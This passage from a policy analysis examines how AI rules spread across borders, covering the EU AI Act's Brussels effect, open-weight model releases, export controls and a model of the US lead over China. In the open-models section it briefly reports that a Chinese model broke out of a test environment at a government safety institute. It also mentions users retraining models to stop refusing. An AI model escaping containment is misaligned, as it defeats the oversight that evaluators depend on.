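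According to Hajdari, the Thomson Reuters Foundation reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with elements of the Code to keep access to the European market. Their alignment matters more for catastrophic risk than the disclosures of a hundred other companies, because so few developers work at the frontier. But the Code binds only its signatories, and the EU has not yet approved a formal technical standard for general-purpose models, according to Schwab and colleagues. Enforcement is also new, and in late August 2026 the EU's AI Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). The Commission may struggle to meet Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity because its evaluation unit is small.

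Rules for uses such as hiring depend more on other legislatures to spread. Someone has to check each employer's system and train the staff who oversee it, so a company that must do this in Spain saves little by also doing it in Chile.

### Copying and parallel drafting

Companies are only half of the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways for a law to spread to other legislatures:

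- Another government may think it a good blueprint.
- The EU may promote it in international institutions.
- Companies that already comply may prefer the same rules at home.
- The EU may reward governments that adopt it, for instance through trade.

The GDPR's adequacy rule did much to spread it abroad. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country whose privacy law the European Commission judges adequate, so governments had a commercial reason to match the European text. The AI Act offers no comparable incentive. International institutions have also done little to spread the duties for frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues excluded the Council of Europe's AI convention from their study because it addresses AI systems in general and imposes no duties specific to general-purpose AI.

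They examined 101 laws, guidelines and strategies in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, as of July 2026. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Binding, economy-wide duties on providers to assess systemic risk were in force only in the EU and South Korea. They drew some of their categories from the AI Act, which makes the EU look the most complete, but this cannot explain why so few of the provisions elsewhere are binding.

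Even a law that resembles an earlier one may not be copied from it. The drafters of both may have borrowed from a third text, or faced the same problem and chosen the same obvious solutions. For example, the AI Act's definition of an AI system draws on the OECD's, so a foreign law with that definition may have taken it from the OECD rather than the EU. Risk tiers and labels for AI-generated images are also weak evidence of copying, since many drafters would think of them independently. An unusual threshold or exemption found in both laws is better evidence, and a committee report that names the earlier law as a source is better still.

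South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024, several months after the EU's AI Act became law, and took effect on 22 January 2026. The two laws are similar in outline but have less in common in their details. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes the Korean law's transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models and broader governance duties.

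| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that marks out the most capable models | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Duties for high-risk or high-impact uses | From December 2027 at the earliest | Since January 2026 |
| Outside assessment before sale | Required for some systems | Optional |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | ₩30 million (about €21,000) |

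AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* gives a Korean compute threshold that is ten times the European one and the same as the one in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. If the Korean drafters borrowed the number at all, they probably took it from the United States.

*Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe, describes the Korean law as having the EU's talk of risk and transparency without its heavy inspections before launch. But most providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act may also assess themselves, according to Almada and Radu (2024) in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, so the contrast is smaller than it sounds. The two laws do differ in their fines. A frontier developer would hardly notice a fine of €21,000, and Korea has deferred fines until January 2027. AlgeriaTech reports that the Korean ministry can suspend a service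 it considers dangerous and can still investigate companies during the grace period, but Yoo (2026) reports that the grace period covers fact-finding investigations too.

SB 53 seems to have been drafted in parallel with the EU's rules rather than copied from them. It addresses the same developers as the EU's frontier duties, but builds on the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", which have no direct European counterparts, according to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite. Brazil's AI bill is closer to a copy. It sorts AI systems into risk classes, and Almada describes it as inspired by the EU's framework, with more emphasis on fundamental rights. The Senate approved it in late 2024 after industry had weakened some provisions, but it had not become law by the end of July 2026.

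Peru has gone further and passed two AI laws that follow the European model. Of these examples, Peru's laws are the easiest to trace to the EU, but they may reduce risk the least, since CEPA reports that analysts warn the country lacks the oversight to make them work.

### Reasons not to copy the AI Act

The AI Act has 113 articles and thirteen annexes, and it uses product-safety law to protect fundamental rights. Almada and Radu attribute this odd combination to the limits of the EU's powers. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based most of the Act on its power over the internal market. The Brazilian and Korean parliaments don't have this constraint, so they have less reason to adopt the same structure. In *The EU AI Act in a global perspective*, Almada (2026) concludes that replicating the Act may be neither necessary nor sufficient to address most countries'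 concerns.

He also expects friction because many countries lack the experts to apply the Act's provisions on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and resistance from some governments that will avoid the European model on purpose to protect their digital sovereignty. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that governments now want language models trained on their own languages and billion-dollar AI companies of their own. A government trying to build an AI industry will think harder about adopting a strict law than a government that only imports AI products.

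Almada and Radu instead object that the Act might do harm by spreading. The Act follows product-safety law in measuring risk as the likelihood of an event times its severity. This suits a faulty lift but not a loss of dignity or the combined effect of many small intrusions. The Act also leaves companies and private standards bodies to turn abstract duties into software requirements. Countries that copy the Act would copy these weaknesses, and might later find it harder to agree on something better. The way the Act measures risk is less of a problem for catastrophic risk, because likelihood and severity are the right things to estimate there, even though no one can estimate them well at present.

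Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that AI rules spread from a single rule-setter. Under experimentalist governance, countries try different approaches to a problem nobody understands well, watch one another's results and borrow selectively. Crum thinks that AI fits this description because its risks are so uncertain, and that the Act fits it too because it consists largely of procedures that regulators can revise. The EU and Korea, for example, would then learn from each other. A country could even help others by trying a rule that fails, provided that it publishes the results, but an index that counts only copied laws would give it no credit for doing so.

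ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* calls the EU's influence "regulatory imperialism" because poorer countries with little say in European rules adopt them for fear of losing market access. Kenya, for instance, adopted a GDPR-style privacy law with European support. It bears the costs of the European model but still has no adequacy decision, which is the main commercial reward.

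This is a fair complaint about how the EU treats its imitators, but ITIF's evidence on economic damage is weaker. According to a study it cites, restrictions on data flows cut South Africa's gross output by 9.1% and its productivity by 3.7% between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR began to apply only at the very end of that period, so these figures cannot measure the effect of copying it. They also concern data law, so they are weak evidence about the cost of testing AI systems. Still, if a country has too few inspectors to enforce a long law, it may well gain more safety from a short one it can enforce.

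### The 2026 delay

The EU has since weakened its own example with the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that postponed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. Companies that were preparing to redesign their products no longer have an immediate reason to do so, and they have 16 more months to find ways of keeping a European version separate.

The delay probably matters more to governments. A country that had copied the high-risk rules on the original timetable would now be enforcing them on its own companies while their European competitors did not yet have to comply. Korea is in a similar position, since its duties for high-impact AI began almost two years before the EU's will. Other legislatures also cannot yet see how the European rules work in practice. The Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (October 2025) argued,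 before the delay became law, that geopolitics had reversed the effect.

The damage may not last. If the EU uses the time to write clearer rules and standards, it will have a better model to offer in 2028 than it had in 2026, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* treats quality as a precondition for a law's influence. The EU also left the duties on general-purpose models in force, so the delay reduces the incentive to copy the product rules much more than the incentive to copy the frontier duties. However, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to extend a code of practice to companies that have not signed it.

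Lax rules can spread as well as strict ones. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* examines whether American deregulation encouraged Europe to hesitate, and Crum lists pushback from the United States, European companies and politicians among the pressures on the Commission. If American policy caused part of the delay, the American regime should lose points under A, just as the EU gains points for laws it inspires in South Korea or Brazil. It is hard to say how much of the delay American policy caused, because the current Commission was already committed to simpler regulation when it took office.

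### How much credit a regime earns

A short formula applies the baseline to foreign laws. If the copied rule removes r points of risk, and the other country would have adopted it anyway with probability p, the credit is

r × (1 − p)

With r = 1 and p = 0.6, the original regime gets 0.4 points. If its example only led the other country to pass its law two years sooner, the original regime gets credit for two years of lower risk. An unenforced law has an r close to zero, even if it closely follows the original.

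The formula assumes that the other country would have had no law if it hadn't copied one. If it might instead have written its own rule that removed r₀ points, the credit becomes r − p × r₀, where p is now the chance that it would have done so. Almada and Radu worry that r₀ may be larger than r. If a country had a 60% chance of passing its own law that removed 2 points, but instead copied a European one that removes 1, the EU's credit is 1 − 0.6 × 2, or −0.2 points.

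Nobody can observe p directly, but some evidence bears on it. A draft that predates the European proposal suggests a high p, and a sudden change of course after the EU acted suggests a low one. For a law like Korea's, which shares the outline of the AI Act but few of its numbers, an analyst should publish a range. If p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the EU gets credit for between 0.2 and 0.7 of each point of risk that the law removes.

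The same test applies to companies. Several frontier developers had published their own safety frameworks before the Code of Practice existed, so the EU should get credit only for what these companies do beyond those frameworks, or for practices they would otherwise have dropped.

An analyst also should not count each country that copies frontier duties as if it protected new people. If twenty countries adopted the EU's duties on frontier models, the same few developers could send them much the same test results they already prepare for the EU. The additional adoptions would still help a little, because a developer that refused to comply would lose twenty more markets. When another country adopts product rules, however, they cover hospitals, employers and software vendors that no earlier law covered. Most of that benefit goes to the adopting country's own residents, so it counts in the EU's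 global score but hardly at all in its full domestic score.

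## Openly released models as an effect of one country's policy on others

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people in nearly every country can download them the same day, whether or not their governments approve. The Brussels effect, by contrast, works only if companies or parliaments abroad decide to follow a rule. Release policy is therefore the most direct spillover in the sum of channels, where it appears as M.

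The releasing country also cannot reverse the effect. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing published weights would achieve little because copies would stay online. Users can also retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. A company can close an abuser's account or repair a faulty filter if the model runs only on its own servers, but not if someone else is running a copy.

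Licence terms do little to control how other countries use an open model. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) describes reports that the Chinese army had begun using a version of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. This broke Meta's terms, but Meta had no means of enforcing them against an army.

### What people abroad gain

Open models are cheap. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models, which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token (the unit of text a model processes). That comparison covers models accessed over the internet and excludes the cost of running one's own copy. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, makes a similar argument about cost to American lawmakers, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers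 to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

Users can also adapt open models to local needs. A government can train one further on its national language, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records abroad. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists control over deployment, data and costs among the advantages for businesses. Independent researchers can study an open model's internals and repeat an experiment years later on the same version.

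A foreign supplier cannot switch off a copy of an open model that runs on a local server, but it can withhold the next version. A country that relies on open models may therefore be more dependent on foreign suppliers in two years than it is today. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing's proposed export controls signal this risk to the start-ups and research institutions that rely on Chinese models.

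M measures only changes in risk, so most of these benefits do not belong in it. Some do, such as when a bank in Nairobi uses an open model to find security flaws in its own systems. An index could publish the other benefits next to the risk score to show what people abroad would lose under a restrictive policy.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. If an equally capable open model is already online, a second one adds little risk. The marginal risk can differ between the releasing country and the rest of the world because what people can already do differs between them.

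An openly released model affects countries differently, partly because their people can already use different models. If an American company publishes a model about as capable as the closed ones Americans can already buy, it adds little to what Americans can do, apart from removing the safeguards. But it may add a lot in a country where American companies do not sell their best models. Countries also differ in how well people can defend themselves. A model that writes convincing scam messages will do more damage where banks rarely check unusual payments.

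Counting the effects on foreigners can strengthen or weaken the case for releasing a model openly. Suppose a country of 50 million people releases a model, and the average resident gains €0.10 from it and loses €0.01 to fraud. The country comes out €4.5 million ahead. If the 8 billion people elsewhere gain and lose at the same rates, they come out €720 million ahead, which strengthens the case for release. But if weaker defences against fraud raise the average foreigner's loss to €0.15, foreigners lose €400 million overall. A government that considered only its residents would approve the release in both cases.

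The baseline also depends on whether we are judging a company or a country. Suppose five companies in one country publish similar models. Each can truthfully claim that its own release adds hardly anything, because the other four would still be available. But the country's release policy covers all five, and without them the best open model in the world might be a year older. Transpacifica reports that Chinese laboratories supply practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models, so a different Chinese policy could remove many of them at once. A score for the Chinese regime should therefore compare the actual world with the world under a different Chinese policy.

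The United States once wrote a kind of marginal test into law. A rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), it exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computing power than the most powerful open one. Restricting exports of a closed model would achieve little if people abroad could already download a stronger one.

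A test that compares each open model only with the one before it has a moving baseline. Each release makes the next one look harmless, even when it is slightly more dangerous. Ten releases that each add 0.2 points of risk might all pass a test that allows 0.3, yet together they add 2 points. Two countries can also use each other's releases to excuse their own. An analyst can avoid this by also measuring the total risk added since a fixed date.

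### How far open models have spread

Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and are the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because one company may download the same file every time it starts a server, while another may download it once and serve a million customers.

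Traffic figures are more direct but cover fewer users. OpenRouter is an American service that passes requests on to many models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. National Law Review gives the same 61% as a share of all traffic, a broader claim. According to Uren, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

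OpenRouter's figures probably exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole market, because its customers can easily switch to whatever is cheapest and the figures leave out people who use OpenAI or Anthropic directly. The figures also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, so the congressional report warns that they could greatly understate the use of open models. Nobody has a good estimate of either error.

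National AI projects are better evidence of dependence, because a government that builds on a foreign model does so deliberately. Singapore moved its flagship model, SEA-LION, to a Qwen base, and the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen. American models underlie more than a third of the national projects that use an open base, according to National Law Review. South Korea was reportedly stricter and dropped Naver from its national programme for relying on components that others had trained.

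In 2024, The Decoder's *China's AI models soar with help from US open-source technology* reported that American open releases were a key driver of Chinese progress, and warned that Chinese open models could become the standard if the West cracked down on its own. Chinese models have since become the default even though Washington did not ban American open models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes this to the unpredictability of American releases. Leading American laboratories do not release even their older models, partly because they fear that rivals would use them to train copies. The shift to Chinese models therefore probably resulted more from companies' commercial decisions than from American law, and the American regime should get little of the blame or credit for it.

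### The gap to the frontier

Estimates from 2026 put the best open models about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, though they come from different tests of different models. Epoch AI put the gap at four months in May, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks in July. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May. In July it judged another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review.

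The gap gives a rough idea of how much risk a leading American company would add by publishing its best model. Others would probably have published something similar in four to eight months anyway, so the release would bring the danger forward by that long. If such a model adds 0.6 points of risk a year, releasing it six months early adds 0.3 points. This assumes that open developers would have caught up without help, and that defenders would gain nothing else from a delay. If defenders need those six months to repair power stations and hospital networks, the early release could add far more risk.

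A model that is six months behind the frontier but refuses nothing can also be more useful to an attacker than a closed frontier model that refuses many dangerous requests. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike. This shows that misuse of open models already crosses borders, but not how much risk these models add, because some of the hackers would have managed with other tools.

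Open models can also be dangerous without being misused. Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, although it did not attack other companies' websites. If a closed model behaves like this after release, its developer can shut it down everywhere, whereas thousands of separate users would have to shut down their own copies of an open model.

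### Release policy in the United States, China and the EU

The American government encourages open models. A White House official told Reuters in November 2026 that the administration had long strongly supported them, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. In August, the White House showed companies a plan for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan leaves out open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, though open models might face review later if they become much more capable.

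Exempting open models from testing is odd if the aim is to prevent harm. The government can still ask a company to restrict a closed model after release, but testing an open model is useful only before release. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, or on the assumption that American open models are too far behind to matter.

The American argument about open models is partly commercial. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to anyone who runs such models, has urged the government to avoid premature restrictions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who sells access to closed models, warns that capable open ones could help people make biological weapons. Such weapons could harm people in any country, but US officials mostly worry about Americans using Chinese models. They have considered making companies disclose such use, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing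 US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, but have not restricted it.

China is closer to regulating what it sends abroad. In October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of these tests:

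- Its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top 10 for certain capabilities.

China's draft export controls would ban exports of some technologies, including AI systems that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The draft was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). A source told Reuters that China expected to adopt it by the end of the year, as The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* reports. Since 16 October, developers have had to register exports of the listed technologies.

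China's draft export restrictions on AI treat open models leniently. They exclude technology that is already public, and the Ministry of Commerce promises automatic licences for open releases, approved more or less on filing, according to its answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases within a week of the announcement. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rule is final.

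Even so, some companies have become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models and that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Removing hacking material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that should still partly work after a user downloads the model, because the user would have to teach it what it never learned. The draft may have prompted these changes, but Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in April, apparently for business reasons.

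The EU's AI Act partially exempts open models. Providers that publish a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence do not have to prepare the technical documentation that other providers owe to regulators and customers. They still have duties on copyright and training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models, open or not, must assess and reduce risks, test the models against attack and report serious incidents.

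Only the EU's computing threshold is low enough to cover current Chinese models. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of China's. But the EU would find it hard to enforce the duties it imposes once a model has been released, because barring the model from the European market doesn't remove existing copies.

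| | Treatment of capable open models | Harm abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Exempt from voluntary testing before release | No known role |
| China | Registration now; automatic licences proposed | Named as a reason for controls |
| EU | Full safety duties above the systemic-risk threshold | Counts only indirectly |

None of the three appears to weigh harm to foreigners when deciding what developers may publish. China's wording comes closest, since its ministry warns that malicious-code technology could endanger the common security of humanity as well as national security. But the tests for large models measure how advanced the technology is and would treat a dangerous model the same as a harmless one of the same size. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market, so an attack on a Kenyan reservoir would not count by itself. Kenyans may still benefit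 if EU rules lead a developer to make the model safer before publishing it.

### The American controls of June 2026

The United States briefly restricted foreign access to two closed models, which gives some idea of what happens when a leading supplier withdraws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5, meant for the general public, and Mythos 5, meant for cybersecurity professionals. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its foreign employees in the United States. The letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

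The legal basis was new. Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It treated access over the internet as an export, although it had long held in published opinions that remote use of software was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the order for Mythos, and on 30 June it ended the order, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Fable returned the next day with extra safeguards. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the government stopped enforcing the older rule on exporting weights in May 2025 and rescinded it in the November 2026 rule on overseas chip rental.

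Informal control continued after the directive ended. In July, Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*. The same month, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The plan for voluntary testing was still unpublished in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the plan prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, other countries would find it harder to test American models themselves.

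### Whether users switch to another country's models

A restriction reduces risk less if the people it shuts out can use a substitute. Suppose a share s of would-be attackers switch to a foreign open model that is q times as useful to them as the restricted one. The restriction then removes a fraction 1 − sq of the risk. If 80% switch and the substitute is half as useful, it removes 60%. If 80% switch and the substitute is 25% more useful, perhaps because its safeguards are weaker, the restriction removes nothing. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which the safeguards on Chinese open models were far easier to bypass than those on American ones, so a q above 1 is possible for some kinds of misuse.

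If an ordinary customer, such as a Brazilian bank, moves from Fable to Qwen, the risk of an attack hardly changes, but American developers lose revenue and the American government loses influence over how the bank uses AI. Studies that count customers therefore provide little evidence about s, which concerns attackers.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June order pushed foreigners towards alternatives, and they cite three events that they say were not a coincidence. The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its model as free from the risk of export controls.

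The order may well have shaped the advertising, but GLM-5.2 must have been nearly ready by then, because a model like it takes a long time to train. Most of the growth in Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic almost certainly came before the order as well, since the share had reached 61% less than three weeks after it. A better test would follow the same foreign customers before and after 12 June. The order's main effect may have been on those customers' plans. At a G7 summit that month, France's president warned that an American off switch would hurt both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it.

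The order may also have had the opposite effect on open models. The Straits Times reported that Chinese officials were meeting companies in July about limiting foreign access to China's best models, amid worry about Mythos. If American secrecy leads China to publish less, restricting closed American models could eventually leave fewer open ones for both attackers and researchers.

How easily users can find substitutes also depends on which country restricts releases. If the United States banned open releases, foreigners could keep using Chinese models, many of which are better than the American open ones. If China banned them, users would have to use older copies, weaker models such as those from France's Mistral, or closed American services. China's release policy therefore has much more influence over the world's open models than America's does. Openness may also affect the race between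 the two countries, since in theory full openness removes the incentive to race.

### Who is responsible for misuse

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, a programmer in a second country strips out its safeguards, and a gang in a third country uses the altered model to attack hospitals in a fourth. It is a mistake to score the first three countries' regimes by dividing the harm among them.

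Suppose the attacks cause 10 points of harm. Without the release, the gang would have used a worse model and caused 6. Without the programmer, someone else would probably have done the same job a little later, and the harm would have been 8. With competent police in its own country, the gang would have caused only 3. The three failures made a difference of 4, 2 and 7 points, which adds up to 13. The total can exceed 10 because fixing one failure leaves less harm for the other fixes to prevent. A score should record the difference each regime made, so the releasing country loses 4 points under M even though the police were more at fault. Shares need to add up to 10 only for deciding who pays compensation.

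The programmer's part counts as an effect of the regime in the country where the programmer works, if a reasonable law there could have prevented it. The amount of computing power used is a poor guide to how much the programmer contributed. The old American rule exempted a closed model built on published weights if the extra training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. Stripping out safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that computation, though the threshold may be a sensible way to decide whether someone has built a new model.

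The releasing country should lose points only for harm that its policy could have reduced. It could, for example, require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed, since attackers will remove them, and to withhold the weights if the results are bad. A licence that bans military use earns almost no credit if no army will obey it. Good uses must count too, so if the bank in Nairobi stops a theft with a Chinese model that it could not have replaced, China's regime gets credit.

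## What rules in the leading country do to its lead over a rival

Opponents of American AI rules often argue that the rules would let China take the lead. This effect is L in the sum of channels. In May 2026, hours before the ceremony, President Trump called off the signing of an order on AI testing because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Two weeks later he signed a milder version, with voluntary government tests 30 days before a model's release instead of 90, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026).

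Some people who worry a great deal about AI risk accept the objection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absolutely correct" in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He proposed widening the lead with export controls, so that a country two years ahead could perhaps use six months of that time to make its own systems safe.

### The direct cost of safety rules

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated what AI safety rules would cost developers. He considered rules such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, under which the largest developers publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results. By his estimate, two nonprofits that run similar tests spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million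 for a large company. That is 0.1% of a training run that he expected to cost at least $25 billion. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He added 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next.

Alexander estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, and thought this gave it a lead of one to two years. If safety rules add 2% to the cost of training, American companies can train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best instead of 10 times. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2% shortens the lead by three to six days.

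Chip exports would shrink the lead far more than the safety rules would. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. By the same conversion, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead in time by 70%. The total stock of chips would change more slowly than these yearly additions, but the effect would still be far larger than that of the safety rules.

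### What has changed since 2025

Alexander's ratio for computing power remains fairly accurate. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) cites an estimate of about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its controls, and an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic campaigns for chip controls and competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in these figures. The Epoch AI data cited earlier imply about 5 to 1 for large clusters. A count by location also misses chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Washington tried to stop this with its November rule on overseas chip rental.

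The estimate of a one- to two-year lead is out of date. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, puts the lead at four to eight months, close to the three to eight months in the assessments cited earlier. Amodei's suggested six months of safety work could now use up the whole lead.

The shorter the lead, the more delay matters relative to money. If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth only six months, a 2% rise in training costs shortens the lead by less than two days. A one-month delay shortens it by a sixth, as much as a 47% rise in training costs would.

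Some proposals are also much stricter than the bills Alexander considered. The AI Futures Project suggests that frontier developers use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Alexander's estimate of 1–2% doesn't cover a rule like that. He allowed that safety rules might one day become strong enough to slow American AI substantially.

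Rohit Krishnan argues in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander on Strange Loop Canon, that a company cannot separate compliance from the rest of its work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but Krishnan thinks it holds the business back by far more than that 2.5% share. He does not measure the effect, and Alexander's 1% already made some allowance for delay. Still, Krishnan is right that delay is the thing to measure.

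It also matters whether the delay grows. If every American model comes out a month late, the lead shrinks by a month and stays there, but if lawyers and auditors slow down every experiment, it keeps shrinking. The 30-day test in Trump's order is a fixed delay that applies only to the release. The developer can keep using the model for its own research in the meantime, while Chinese developers have to wait another 30 days to copy it.

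Krishnan adds that the answer depends on several other unknowns, including how fast AI improves and how long China would need to catch up. He had Anthropic's Claude assign probabilities to 1,024 combinations of them. Those probabilities are not evidence, but we can model one of the unknowns, catch-up time.

### How long a rival needs to catch up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower. The follower advances by doing its own research, at speed a, and by picking up the leader's techniques, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month diffusion closes a fraction δ of the capability gap G, so the follower advances at a speed of a + δG. Diffusion is fast when there is a lot to copy and slows as the follower catches up.

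Suppose the leader stops and a stays constant. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

For example, if both countries advance by one unit a month until the leader stops, a six-month lead is a gap of six units. If a fifth of the follower's progress comes from its own research and four fifths from diffusion, a is 0.2 and δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.133. The catch-up time is 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12 months. The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months, but needs about another six for the rest because there is less and less to copy. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

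The 12 months are an assumption, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards from that estimate to find the share of diffusion that fits it. The share would have to be 94% if the lead were four months instead of six, and 58% if it were eight.

If the leader slows to a speed v instead of stopping, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. At half speed it settles at 2.25 units, and if the leader then stopped, the follower would catch up in about seven months. A leader that stays below the follower's own research speed eventually loses its lead. Alexander's 2% has little effect here because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so 2% less computing power slows the leader by about 1% and shortens the catch-up time by about two days.

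In Gan's full model, the follower's research accelerates because its computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research. A country therefore cannot save its lead for later. Even if both countries paused for a year and the gap stayed the same, the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 8.6 because its stock of chips would have grown.

### Chip controls and security

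In Gan's main case, the follower's own research is as slow as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's computing power. China has much more than that. Gan also calculates the catch-up time for stronger followers, all six months behind. The table converts his research speeds into computing power using the square-root rule.

| Follower's computing power, as a share of the leader's | Share of its early progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
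|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 50% | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 months |

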